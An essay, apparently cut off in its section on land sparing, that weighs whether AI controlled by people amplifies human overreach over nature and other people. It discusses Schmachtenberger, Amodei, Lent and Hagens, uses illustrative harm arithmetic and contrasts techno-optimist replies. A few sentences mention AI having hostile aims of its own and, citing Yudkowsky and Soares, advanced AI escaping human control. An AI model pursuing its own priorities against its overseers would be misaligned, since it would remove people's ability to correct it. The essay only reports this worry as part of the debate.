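# Does AI Make Human Overreach Worse? The Argument That It Adds to Our Power over Nature and over Other People

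## Humanity's existing power over nature and over people

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that machines will escape human control, while others worry about machines that do exactly what people want. The second group thinks people already misuse a good deal of their power over forests, oceans, animals and one another. Their argument, called the amplifier argument, is that if AI makes people better at reaching their current goals, it will add to the damage those goals already do. Some opponents expect better tools to repair the damage, some think laws and institutions decide the outcome, and some doubt that people will keep hold of the new power. Hardly anyone disputes the argument's starting point, which is that humans dominate the planet, a small minority of people owns most of the wealth, and a few governments do most of the military spending.

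### Power over, overreach and overshoot

Philosophers distinguish "power to" from "power over". Power to is the ability to do something, as when a tractor lets a farmer plough more than a spade would. Power over is a relation between two parties. On the minimal test in Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She might hurt him directly, by breaking his arm. She might change his options, by threatening to break his arm unless he hands over his company's secrets. Or she might change his beliefs and desires, by showing him evidence that leaking the secrets would do the public good. The last case counts even though it involves no threat or lie, because Lazar holds that power is everywhere and not necessarily bad.

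How much we should worry about power over people depends on its degree (whether Alice can decide if Bob lives, or only which adverts he sees), its scope (how much of Bob's life she can reach) and its concentration (how many people like Bob she has power over). Lazar adds the case of an evenly split electorate in which one party can nudge each voter by a fraction of a percent. No single voter has much to complain about, yet that party may well decide who governs.

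Lazar writes about power over people, though he notes in passing that people can hold power over animals too. His account needs some adjustment to cover a wetland or a fish stock. A wetland has no plans to thwart, so "getting it to do otherwise" makes little sense, and only the part of his account about directly affecting how things go for the other party still applies. To cover both people and nature, power over others can be defined as the ability to decide what happens to them, whether they are people, animals or ecosystems, without needing their agreement.

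The word "humanity" raises a second problem. Lazar separates groups, which have some internal structure for making decisions, from aggregates, which are just collections. Humanity is an aggregate. Billions of people warmed the atmosphere through separate decisions, such as heating a house or shipping a container, without anyone deciding to warm it. Each logger, ministry and fishing fleet has a little power over nature, and their combined power is enormous, but nobody controls it.

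Overreach means using power beyond what the affected people or ecosystems can bear, or beyond what the user can foresee and correct. A fleet that takes more fish than the stock can replace is overreaching, and so is a company that sells a chemical in large quantities before anyone has checked what it does in rivers. The company is overreaching even if the chemical turns out to be harmless, because it had no way to know that or to get the chemical back. Ecological overshoot is a narrower term for using resources and producing waste faster than ecosystems can renew or absorb them.

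### Tools, fire and language

On The Great Simplification, the podcast of his colleague Nate Hagens, Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about risks to civilisation, gave an account of how people gained this power. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and technology as intelligence applied to achieving them, which includes laws and languages. On his definitions, stone tools are an innovation in matter, fire is an innovation in energy, and language is an innovation in information.

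Human tools and techniques change much faster than the equipment of other animals. A cheetah hunts with its body, which can improve only by genetic selection. When cheetahs get slightly faster, they catch the slower gazelles, the survivors breed, and the next gazelles are faster too, so the system stays roughly in balance. People can improve a spear by thinking about it. Fire let them live in colder places and eat foods they could not eat raw, without waiting for their bodies to change.

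Hunting mammoths took both tools and cooperation. Schmachtenberger points out that eight people with bare hands can't kill a mammoth, and neither can one person with a spear. A band with spears and a shared plan can, and the surplus calories feed a bigger band. He sees farming and then oil as later rounds of the same process. His account is more a classification than a finding, and he warned his listeners that it was high-level and left out a great deal.

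In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that individual humans are not especially good at surviving on their wits, but are good at learning from each other. One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The men fell back on nardoo, a fern that the local Aboriginal people ate routinely, but they did not prepare it in the local way that makes it safe, and they wasted away as they kept eating it. Nothing was wrong with their brains, but they lacked a recipe that generations of people had worked out and handed down, probably without anyone knowing exactly why each step helped.

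Schmachtenberger also thinks that groups, rather than lone individuals, survived or died out, but the two accounts differ on where human power comes from. If Henrich is right, a technology that changes how people store, copy and pass on know-how should affect human power more than one that makes each person slightly smarter.

Experts have argued for decades over whether early hunters wiped out the mammoths. Large mammals vanished from Australia, the Americas and much of northern Eurasia over roughly the last fifty thousand years, often not long after people arrived. The palaeoecologist Paul Martin based his "overkill" hypothesis on that timing. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer objected that nobody has found kill sites for most of the lost North American species, and that the climate there was also changing sharply as the last ice age ended. Many researchers now accept some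 mixture of hunting and climate and disagree about the proportions on each continent. Schmachtenberger is too quick to treat the human role as settled.

His wider point doesn't depend on it, though. Long before industry, people hunted species to local extinction, stripped hillsides of trees and ruined topsoil, and some societies collapsed along with their land. But they could not damage the whole biosphere. Schmachtenberger dates that ability to industrial technology.

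### How much of the living world people now command

Animal mass is a crude measure of human dominance, but the result is hard to dispute. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, puts total vertebrate mass at about 300 million tons 11,000 years ago, when there were perhaps 4 million people, and at 1,850 million tons by 2015. Domesticated animals made up 76 percent of the 2015 total, people 23 percent and wildlife 1 percent. The tally leaves out birds, amphibians, seals and sea lions. It can't include ocean fish either, because by most estimates they outweigh people and livestock combined, so it is best read as a figure for land animals.

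Estimates of the total mass of wild mammals vary with the method. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, defend their own estimate against an approach that scales up from local population densities. That approach gives 55 million tonnes for 158 species, which they consider unreasonably high, partly because ten of the species make up about 85 percent of the mass. Even if that figure is right, those 158 species would weigh about 3 percent as much as people and domesticated animals, which total some 1,830 million tons.

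The historical comparison is less certain than the present-day one. According to a widely cited estimate, humans have increased the biomass of large land mammals, including humans themselves, by a factor of 4.5. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the "before" figure rests on input values that its author only judged to be the most reasonable. If ancient herds were larger than he assumed, the factor would be smaller, but the wild share of today's biomass would be the same.

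A second measure, and arguably a better one, is the share of plant growth that people take or prevent, since nearly everything that eats on land ultimately depends on plants. Ecologists call this the human appropriation of net primary production. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* calculates it by taking the growth that would occur under today's climate if nobody used the land, then subtracting what is left in ecosystems after harvest. The difference therefore includes both the crops people harvest and the growth lost where a field or car park replaced more productive vegetation.

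People now take about a quarter of potential plant growth on land, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord*, a Swedish magazine's report on this year's planetary assessment. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* repeats an older, much-quoted estimate of 33 percent, and researchers have found 60 to 100 percent in some regions. The methods differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that people have started to take less. Total plant growth may have risen by a fifth in fifty years, but much of it is single crops in large fields, which are of little use to most wild species.

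The broadest measure is the set of planetary boundaries: nine estimated limits on human change to the Earth system, beyond which the risk of large or irreversible damage rises. Researchers proposed the framework in 2009. The scientists behind the Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, find that human activity has now crossed seven of the nine. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* breaks them down by severity:

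| Status in 2026 | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; biosphere integrity (extinctions and the human share of plant growth); nitrogen and phosphorus flows; synthetic chemicals and plastics |
| Increasing risk | Land use; freshwater; ocean acidification |
| Within the limit | Ozone layer; airborne particles (though over the regional limit in South Asia) |

All seven are getting worse. Carbon dioxide, for example, stands at 426 parts per million against a boundary of 350.

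The boundaries mark where scientists judge that risk begins to climb, so crossing one does not necessarily bring sudden collapse, and someone who tolerates more risk could draw them further out. The trend can also reverse. According to the companion site to the assessment, Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), the ozone layer was thinning fast until governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it is now healing. The healing has slowed lately, but people noticed this overreach and largely corrected it.

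### Power over other people

Wealth is the easiest kind of power over people to measure, though money is not automatically power over anyone. It becomes power when its owner can use it to affect other people's options or beliefs, in Lazar's sense, by hiring or firing, lending or refusing to lend, buying a newspaper, or funding a candidate. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of adults own three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2 percent. Fewer than 60,000 people hold three times as much as that poorer half, and their share of world wealth has risen from almost 4 percent in 1995 to over 6 percent now. The link to politics is at least partly visible in France and South Korea, where the richest 10 percent of citizens provide most political donations.

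The same researchers assign the greenhouse gas emissions of private firms to the firms' owners, in proportion to their shares, and find that the richest tenth account for 77 percent of those emissions. This probably overstates how much control most of those people have, since someone who owns a small part of an oil company through a pension fund has no say in where it drills. The people who do have a say rarely include those living next to the well.

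People also hold power over one another through military force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, the highest it has ever recorded and the eleventh yearly rise in a row. That was 2.5 percent of world GDP, or $352 per person. The United States, China, Russia, Germany and India spent 58 percent of it.

Total military spending has grown while becoming less concentrated. The American share has been shrinking since 2020 and fell by 4.3 percentage points in 2025 alone, to 33 percent, while the rest of the world spent 9.2 percent more than the year before. Part of that drop occurred because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and the United States cut its aid sharply, which lowered its recorded spending without shrinking its own forces. Still, military spending has spread out somewhat while wealth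 has become more concentrated at the very top, so it is too simple to say that power was already concentrating before AI.

### AI systems in late 2026

AI, in Lazar's broad sense, covers computer systems that draw inferences from data, generate text and images, pursue goals within set limits and learn from past behaviour. The best-known systems of late 2026 grew out of large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from enormous quantities of text. They write, translate, summarise and argue, and people increasingly give them whole jobs. Given an instruction in ordinary words, such a system can write a program, run it, read the error messages and fix the fault, using other software as needed. These systems still make mistakes, people check their work to very different degrees, and they run in data centres that use a lot of electricity. "Extends language and technology"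 is a fair description of AI, because language, which for most of history coordinated the people who used tools, can now also operate the tools directly. The text these systems learn from is also the written part of the inherited know-how that Henrich thinks first made humans powerful. The description does assume that people stay in control. Lazar treats an automated system as a tool for as long as those who built or deployed it can effectively control it. Once a system acts on what it has learned for itself, faster and more widely than they can manage, he thinks the power may belong to the system.

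## The argument that AI adds to power already misused

The amplifier argument, which concerns AI that stays under human control, has three premises:

1. People already have more power over nature and over one another than they have restraint in using it.
2. AI makes people better at reaching their goals.
3. The goals people pursue with AI will mostly stay the ones that competition rewards, such as profit, economic growth and military advantage.

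Supporters conclude that AI will increase overreach. That doesn't strictly follow, because restraint might grow as well. Supporters disagree about how likely that is.

The shortest version of this argument comes from Dennis Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of what happens when population and industry keep expanding on a finite planet. As Hagens recalls their conversation, Meadows said that new tools don't change people's goals but amplify the priorities of whoever holds them.

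### Power over nature as power over people

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, gave the best-known argument for linking power over nature with power over people in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He thought that what we call humanity's power over nature is always a power that some people hold over others, with nature as the instrument. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. An air passenger can fly only if the airline agrees to carry him and the government lets the plane take off, and an enemy can use the same invention to bomb him. Lewis thought contraception gives the living power over later generations, since the living decide who will be born.

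Lewis's point was that some people would depend on others even if everyone behaved well. He said explicitly that he was not complaining about abuse, which better morals could cure. This only partly supports the amplifier argument, because it gives a good reason to think that more power over nature brings more power over people, but not that anyone ends up worse off. Somebody controls the supply of every vaccine, yet vaccinated people are far better off than they would be without it. The same goes for AI. The company that trained a model, the firms that make its chips and the government that licenses their export can all withhold it, whether or not they ever do.

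In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that responsibility grows with power. He reasoned that older moral philosophy could concentrate on how people treat those near them, because nobody could do lasting damage to nature or to people centuries away. Industrial technology made such damage possible, and people's power to act grew faster than their ability to foresee the results. Jonas concluded that whoever can damage the conditions for future human life has a duty to protect those conditions, even though future people can't ask for protection or give anything in return. He also held that when humanity's survival is at stake, decision-makers should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

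A well-known weakness of that last rule is that people can forecast a bad outcome for almost any choice, including doing without a technology. A government that declines to develop a medicine also takes a risk. The rule makes more sense for irreversible damage, and I'll come back to it when I discuss such damage.

### Intelligence without wisdom

On The Great Simplification in 2023, Schmachtenberger explained the gap between power and restraint by saying that human intelligence is "unbound by wisdom". By wisdom he means roughly the ability to notice what a goal leaves out, and he thinks any definition worth having includes restraint. One of his examples is the Jewish Sabbath. Without it, some people would work seven days a week, get ahead, and force everyone else to do the same. A strict rule for all of them protects a day on which they can ask which goals are worth pursuing.

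Schmachtenberger doesn't think the trouble requires bad people. For example, an agency whose job is to end hunger, and whose budget depends on how many people it feeds, can meet its target with fertilisers and pesticides that ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones at sea. The staff may be kind and careful, but the target doesn't include soil, and an official who insisted on protecting it would feed fewer people that year and might lose their job. He thinks this happens so often because reaching a narrow goal is much easier intellectually than working out its side effects. An engineer can define the goal, measure it and test the product, but the side effects fall on people nobody considered, in ways nobody thought to measure.

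The Consilience Project, a publication Schmachtenberger helped to found, gives leaded petrol as a real example. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, proposed adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and it worked very well. But lead damages children's brains, and in 1979 alone American cars released more than 200 million pounds of it into the air. The last country to ban the fuel did so only in 2021. The Project concludes that today's biggest problems are a direct result of humanity's success in reaching its goals.

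I think that is too simple. Public-health scientists warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the industry sold it anyway, so the failure was at least as much about who got to decide as about foresight. The writers themselves note that manufacturers often knew about the harm. They also list asbestos, DDT, thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx, and say these are only the visible cases of something that happens with most new technologies. They may be right, but to show it they would need to count all innovations, including the ones that turned out fine, rather than list disasters.

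AI matters to Schmachtenberger because it is useful for so many other things. Computing helps people design drones, drugs, weapons, adverts, financial products and the next generation of chips, and AI extends this help to tasks that used to need a clever human. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, don't make anyone better at genetic engineering. A program that searches a chemical database for medicines can also search it for poisons, so a developer who builds a system for a good purpose also makes it easier for other people to pursue their own purposes, including harmful ones.

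For this reason he calls AI an accelerant of existing dangers, while other writers treat it as one more danger. He says this holds for AI "as used by" the institutions that now make the decisions. He calls himself a techno-optimist, on the condition that something other than the present economic system builds the technology and sets its purpose. He says little about what that alternative would look like and admits that bringing it about is the tricky part.

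### Goals that competition rewards

Schmachtenberger uses a thought experiment about the plough to answer the objection that people could simply choose better goals for AI. He says it did not happen in exactly this way anywhere. One group of people hunts buffalo, protects the calves and believes in the spirit of the animal. Another group castrates a bull, puts it to the plough and whips it all day. The hunters find this repulsive and refuse to copy it. But the ploughing group gets far more food, grows faster, survives bad winters better, and wins when the two groups fight over land. The plough has become compulsory, or "obligate" in his word, for anyone who wants to survive next to people who have it. Writers on AI call this a multipolar trap, a competition in which everyone does something they would all prefer nobody did, because anyone who abstains alone loses.

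He uses China's annexation of Tibet as a historical example. The reason China won was not that Tibetans led worse lives. He likewise thinks it naive just to reject technology, because the people who reject it lose their say in what happens next.

His other example of refusal, the Amish, suggests the opposite. Amish communities in North America reject much modern technology, yet their numbers have grown quickly. They can do so because they live in a country whose laws protect them from neighbours with better tools. The pressure to adopt a tool is therefore much stronger between armed rivals than between farmers under one legal system. Schmachtenberger would probably agree, since he points out that a state can protect its own forests from loggers but nobody can do the same for the oceans. So the premise about competition is stronger for armies than for, say, hospitals.

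Even inside one country, he thinks the market selects for people who play down risk. Developers who see mainly the opportunity get to market first, win the customers and investors, and spend some of the money on lobbying. Developers who study the risks first either arrive late or conclude that they have nothing safe to sell. One of his examples is OpenAI, which its founders set up as a non-profit with safety as a central aim and which was soon racing its rivals. (He also describes it as a subsidiary wholly owned by Microsoft, which is wrong. Microsoft was a large investor.)

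Jeremy Lent, who writes about the roots of the ecological crisis, blames capitalism in *AI and Ecocivilization*. He proposes "Windigo's Law", named after a mythical monster that grows hungrier as it eats, which says that capital never stops exploiting new opportunities in its search for greater returns. In practice, an entrepreneur with a good idea gets funding only if investors expect a large profit, and success brings more pressure to make money from the idea quickly and stay ahead of competitors. As a result, the uses of AI that get built are mostly the profitable ones. Lent applies this argument to environmental uses too, because he thinks firms always turn efficiency into more production.

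This is hard to dispute as a description of what venture investors fund, but governments, universities and charities also fund technology. A profitable use need not be harmful either, since people also pay for medicine, and Lent accepts that AI could cure most diseases. Capitalism may also be the wrong thing to blame. Schmachtenberger says that communist and feudal societies did much of the same damage, and the Soviet Union did dry up most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton. If he is right, an economy without investors would still have the problem as long as its ministries and armies competed over narrow targets.

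Hagens adds government debt to the list of pressures. He thinks many states can no longer stabilise their finances through spending cuts or reform, so they are betting that AI will produce enough growth to keep their promises credible. If so, they won't want to slow it down. He says some of this is speculation.

Schmachtenberger and Meadows disagree about whether tools affect what their owners want. Meadows holds that they don't, while Schmachtenberger thinks tools change their users, and that someone who beats an ox all day will stop believing in the spirit of the buffalo. Schmachtenberger's view strengthens the premise about goals in one way, by explaining how competitive goals spread to people who didn't start with them. It also allows for a remedy, because if tools can narrow people's goals, people could design others to broaden them. Schmachtenberger thinks a social network could have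 done this if its designers had aimed at users' psychological development rather than at holding their attention for advertisers.

### Technological adolescence

The astronomer Carl Sagan also worried about the gap between power and restraint, partly because he wanted to know how many other civilisations might exist, which depends on how long they last once they can destroy themselves. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he imagined species on many worlds discovering science, quickly gaining enormous power, and then either setting limits on what their members may do or perishing. In the film of his novel *Contact*, an astronomer says that if she could ask aliens only one question, it would be how they survived their "technological adolescence".

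*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) starts from that scene. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in January that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appearing in a data centre around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The amplifier argument covers his worries that terrorists could hire these geniuses, that a dictator or a company could use them to seize power, and that the profits might go to very few people even if the geniuses did only honest work. It does not cover his worry that they might have hostile aims of their own.

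Hagens answered Amodei within days. He had already changed his mind about AI by then, having told Schmachtenberger in 2023 that he used to think resource limits mattered more. He likes Amodei's image, but points out that such a country would need electricity, copper, water and land, and that Amodei writes almost nothing about ecological limits. Amodei does mention the water that data centres use, but only to say that it isn't a real problem. Hagens then asks whether the adulthood at the end of the story is possible, since the geniuses might speed up our approach to the limits instead of helping us avoid them.

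Much of the argument depends on economic growth. Amodei discusses a scenario in which the economy grows by 10 to 20 percent a year. Hagens says that means doubling every five to ten years, which understates the pace. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10 percent and in under four at 20 percent. After 25 years at 10 percent, it would be almost eleven times its present size. Even if each unit of output then needed 90 percent less material, total material use would be slightly higher than now. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that growth will solve everything. But the calculation treats all growth alike, and a cure for a disease adds to output without using much copper. Hagens raises a good question about the effects of such growth but doesn't show that they must be bad.

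Amodei's adolescence metaphor is more comforting than it should be. Most adolescents grow up just by getting older, with adults around to stop their worst mistakes. Humanity has no such supervision, and its institutions may not mature with time. Amodei writes that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain at all, but he thinks the odds are good if people act decisively.

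Quartz reads the essay partly as a positioning statement, in which a man helping to lead a gold rush presents his own firm as the one that voices its worries. His warnings could still be right, but this is a reason to look carefully at which remedies he rules out. In January he ruled out stopping AI development or even slowing it substantially because, he argued, authoritarian states would carry on. He proposed denying them advanced chips for a few years, so that democracies could be more careful and still stay ahead.

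### Three strengths of the argument

Lent, Amodei and Hagens would probably all agree that AI adds to dangerous power, but they are making claims of very different strength.

Lent writes that AI, whatever its potential benefits, will intensify extraction and exploitation as long as people develop it within the current system.

Amodei thinks harm will grow unless restraint does too. He thinks laws, company standards, safety research and export controls could keep the danger in check, even if no one replaces the economic system first.

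**AI is already increasing harm.** Lent and Hagens both say this, and Hagens thinks data centres are already outbidding other users for energy and water.

Lent's claim applies only "within our current system", and he expects the dangers of AI to push people towards a better one. Schmachtenberger argues much the same. All of them therefore think that enough change would prevent the harm, but they disagree about how much is enough. Amodei thinks it would mostly take regulation, while Lent thinks it would take an economy that no longer puts returns to capital first.

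If Lent means that the present system can never restrain a profitable technology, he is wrong, because governments under global capitalism banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and, eventually, leaded petrol. He could fairly answer that each was a specific substance with a substitute, and that nobody has restrained a general-purpose technology on that scale. These bans are therefore weak evidence of how likely restraint is for AI.

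The claim that AI is already increasing harm needs evidence that harm is greater than it would have been without AI. Crossed planetary boundaries, the growing fortunes of the richest and rising military budgets support the premise that power exceeds restraint. But they are very weak evidence of AI's effect, because these trends started before today's systems existed.

AI could add to carbon dioxide emissions without having nearly as large an effect as Hagens suggested, and exaggeration doesn't help the argument. In 2023 Hagens asked why climate campaigners weren't discussing AI as something that could take the carbon dioxide concentration to 500 parts per million within a decade. The concentration is now 426 parts per million, and at the recent pace of roughly 3 a year it would reach 500 in about 25 years.

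### A simple model of harm

It helps to write the argument as a multiplication:

harm = capability × share aimed at harmful ends × share not prevented or repaired

The middle term, the share of capability aimed at harmful ends, has to include ends with harmful side effects, or it would miss nearly everything Schmachtenberger worries about. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers are only an illustration. Suppose capability is 100, people aim 30 percent of it at harmful ends, and they fail to prevent or repair 80 percent of the result. Then harm is 100 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 24.

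If AI doubles capability while people's goals stay the same, as the argument assumes, harm rises to 48. To bring it back to 24, the last factor has to fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The table gives the same calculation for larger increases in capability.

| Capability | Largest share that can go unprevented if harm is to stay at 24 | Share people must prevent or repair | Amount they must prevent or repair |
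|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 20% | 6 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 60% | 36 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 80% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 92% | 276 |

In this example, capability doubles, but the share of harm that people prevent has to triple, and the amount they prevent has to rise sixfold. The increases are this large because people start out preventing so little. If they already prevented 80 percent, they would only have to reach 90 percent when capability doubled. People often say that restraint must "keep pace" with capability, which wrongly suggests that both have to double.

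In this model, Lent and Amodei disagree about how far the two shares can fall. Lent thinks they can't fall much under capitalism, so harm rises roughly in step with capability. Amodei thinks they can, and he is in effect betting that they will fall fast enough to offset growing capability. If capability grows by 10 percent a year, the product of the two shares has to shrink by about 9 percent a year to keep harm constant.

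I think the most serious problem with this argument is that preventing harm is also a goal. If AI makes people better at reaching their goals, it helps the inspector who tests river water as well as the company that pollutes the river. Capability and restraint are then not separate quantities, and doubling capability might also strengthen restraint. To get from "AI amplifies everything" to "AI amplifies harm", supporters have to show that it helps the people who cause harm more than the people who prevent it.

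Schmachtenberger has two reasons for thinking so. The first is that side effects are harder to work out than direct effects. AI might well weaken this reason, since computers are good at tracing many small consequences through a lot of data. The second is that money goes to the people who see opportunities, while those who study the risks run tiny non-profits. Better software won't change that by itself, because an inspector still needs a salary and the legal power to close a factory.

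Restraint can also cause harm. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state, and that the tools democracies build against autocracies could be turned on their own citizens. Schmachtenberger sees a choice between two bad futures, one in which nobody can restrain competing groups and one in which a central authority restrains everyone else without any check on its own power. A government could reduce pollution by gaining far more control over its population, and a total that combined the two would not show the increase in control.

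Finally, the model measures only harm. At a capability of 200, people also have 140 units aimed at harmless or good ends, up from 70. Schmachtenberger admits that if his daughter were dying of cancer, he wouldn't want to hear about slowing down a system that might save her. Someone could reasonably accept more total harm for enough benefit. But the patient who benefits and the people harmed in the fishing village downstream are different people, and the villagers haven't agreed to the exchange.

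### Damage that nobody can undo

So far, a unit of harm has counted the same whether it is dirty air or an extinct species. Suppose 24 units of harm are done each year, and a quarter of that, 6 units, is permanent. Even if yearly harm stays at 24, the permanent damage keeps growing, reaching 60 units after ten years and 300 after fifty. If people and ecosystems repair a tenth of the remaining repairable damage each year, the damage from the other 18 units a year levels off at 180, when yearly repairs equal the 18 units added.

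Timing also matters. Suppose AI doubles harm to 48 units a year, and lawmakers take ten years to bring it back down to 24. In the meantime, people do 240 units of extra damage, 60 of them permanent. Amodei's condition should therefore be the stricter one that harm grows unless restraint grows in time.

Some environmental damage can be reversed, and some can't. The ozone layer is healing because governments stopped the damage before it became permanent. Banning leaded petrol stopped the exposure but couldn't undo the harm to people exposed as children. The "forever chemicals" known as PFAS, used in non-stick pans and waterproof clothing, have spread into rainfall in remote places. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that removing even one small group of them would cost far more than the world's annual economic output.

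Jonas's rule about bad forecasts is strongest in cases like these. When a company can withdraw a mistake, it makes sense to try things and fix what goes wrong, because too much caution delays the benefits. But the company won't get to learn from a mistake that nobody can withdraw. Some damage might also speed up once it passes a threshold, in which case even the modest arithmetic above would be too optimistic. Schmachtenberger believes several ecological tipping points are close, and that passing them would cancel the gains even for the winners.

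### Who is "humanity"?

The premises refer to "people" and their goals, but humanity is only an aggregate and can't choose goals. Schmachtenberger makes a related point, that an indigenous people who lost their land would give a very different history of progress from the winners', as would an extinct species if we could ask it.

Some writers on this side of the debate are careless about who "we" are. Dave Rollo, in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026), begins with humans as the "undisputed masters" of the planet who shape it to "our" needs. When he gets to AI, a few people in the technology industry are taking the gamble without our consent. "Our" includes those few people in the first case and excludes them in the second. If a few people are taking the risk now, a few people may also have made many of the earlier decisions about forests and oil.

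The answer changes the arithmetic. Split the 100 units of capability so that a powerful group holds 80 and aims 35 percent of it at harmful ends, while everyone else holds 20 and aims 10 percent at them. That gives 28 + 2 = 30 harmful units, and 24 after prevention, just as before. Now AI adds another 100 units:

| Who gets the extra capability | Harmful units | Harm after prevention |
|---|---|---|
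| All to the powerful group | 65 | 52 |
| Split in the old proportions | 60 | 48 |
| All to everyone else | 40 | 32 |

Total harm rises in all three rows even though nobody's goals have changed, but the increase in the first row is more than three times the increase in the last. I assumed that the powerful group has a higher harmful share. That could be true simply because they can more easily push the harm from what they do onto others, even if they are no worse as people.

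Lewis would expect the first row, since he thought every new power over nature would end up with the people who could withhold it. But spreading power more widely isn't automatically safer. Schmachtenberger points out that many of the people who want to kill strangers have lacked the skill to do it on a large scale, and that cheap, capable tools remove that protection. A few such people among "everyone else" would make the last row much worse.

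### Which premises opponents reject

Few opponents deny the facts behind the premise that human power exceeds human restraint, but some would object to calling most of that power misused, since people now live much longer and healthier lives.

People who expect better tools to repair the damage agree that AI will make people more capable, and they see that as the solution. In the model's terms, they think the share of harm that goes unprevented falls as capability rises, because greater capability brings both cleaner technology and the money to pay for it.

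People who trust institutions reject the premise about goals. They say competition rewards whatever the rules allow, so a country that taxes pollution or breaks up monopolies will get different uses out of the same AI. Hagens largely agrees with them on this point, since he thinks most harm comes from bad incentives and captured regulators rather than a lack of intelligence.

The remaining opponents doubt that the power AI gives people to reach their goals will stay with people. Hagens has started to wonder about this himself. He draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to escape human control. From them he takes the idea that developers grow these systems in training without fully understanding the result. If that's right, Meadows's remark about tools no longer fits, because an AI system may have priorities of its own.

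## The view that better tools are how overreach gets corrected

People who see greater capability as the cure for overreach argue that correcting a harm takes science and technology. Someone has to detect the harm, which takes instruments and a theory of what the readings mean. Someone then has to find a substitute for whatever causes it and make that substitute cheap enough that even people who don't care about the harm will buy it. Poor societies with little science struggle at every step. On this view, the dangerous period comes when people can damage the atmosphere but can't yet measure or repair the damage, and they get through it by learning more.

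### Problems as missing knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most general version of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people could bring about any physical change the laws of nature allow, if they knew how. If they can't cure a disease or cool a planet, either physics forbids it or they lack the knowledge. He expects solutions to keep creating new problems, but he thinks people can solve each of them.

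Deutsch also answers the complaint that people act beyond their foresight. Nobody can predict future discoveries in detail, because that would mean having already made them. Some harms will therefore always be a surprise, and a society that relies only on avoiding them will be helpless when one arrives. It also needs enough wealth and science to recover. He recalls an argument from the 1970s that colour television couldn't last because its red phosphor needed europium, a scarce element. Manufacturers later moved to other kinds of screen.

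His principle doesn't cover how long a solution will take, though. People can suffer for a long time from a problem that is solvable in principle, especially if those who could solve it aren't the ones suffering. Lead-free ways to stop engine knock existed in the 1920s, but some drivers were still burning leaded petrol almost a century later.

### Mastery over nature

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, describes progress as people taking control of their own fate. He thinks calls to live in harmony with nature usually amount to calls for people to do less. Nature is indifferent to us, he says, and produces smallpox as well as sunshine. Every organism changes its surroundings, and cyanobacteria probably caused a mass extinction when they added oxygen to the air about two billion years ago. People, unlike cyanobacteria, can find out what they are doing to the atmosphere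 and limit the harm.

Crawford follows the writer Stewart Brand in treating ecosystems as infrastructure, which people should maintain as carefully as a sewer or a power grid. But he would also improve on nature, with canals, dams and land reclaimed from the sea. He argues that wealth and technology also let people be kinder. Some Native American hunters drove whole herds of bison off cliffs, leaving up to 18 feet of compacted remains at one site in Montana, whereas many shoppers now pay extra for free-range eggs. That comparison makes the present look better than it is, because modern technology also produced the battery cage.

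He makes a mistake about a formula that environmental scientists often use:

impact = people × affluence × technology

Crawford concludes that reducing impact must mean fewer, poorer people with less technology. But the formula's last term normally stands for the impact of each unit of consumption, which better technology can lower. Suppose the population grows by a fifth and average consumption doubles. Total impact stays level if each unit of consumption does 58 percent less damage, because 1 ÷ (1.2 × 2) is about 0.42. The formula is therefore consistent with Crawford's optimism, and it can be used to calculate how much technology would have to reduce the impact of each unit.

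Crawford also rejects the idea that nature has value apart from people. He argues that the interests of different species conflict, so whatever helps the zebra harms the lion. But people's interests conflict too, and that doesn't mean people have no interests. If only human preferences count, then much of what Schmachtenberger calls damage counts as damage only if enough people mind it. More capability can't settle whether nature has value apart from people.

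### Sparing land

The ecomodernists, a group of environmentalists close to the Breakthrough Institute in California, want people to use advanced technology so that they need less of the planet. They support nuclear power, genetically modified crops and dense cities. Crawford agrees with them on most things but, unlike them, sees no need to shrink humanity's footprint. Their view is therefore the better test of whether greater capability can correct overshoot.

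Ecomodernists' main idea for farming is land sparing, which means growing more food on each hectare and leaving the rest to wildlife. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015) says that the land needed to feed an average person has halved since the mid-1960s. World population grew from about 3.3 billion to 7.4 billion over the same period. Together, these figures imply that total farmland grew by roughly a tenth (2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1). At the old yields, it would have more than doubled. Better farming therefore prevented a large loss of wild land but returned little land to nature.

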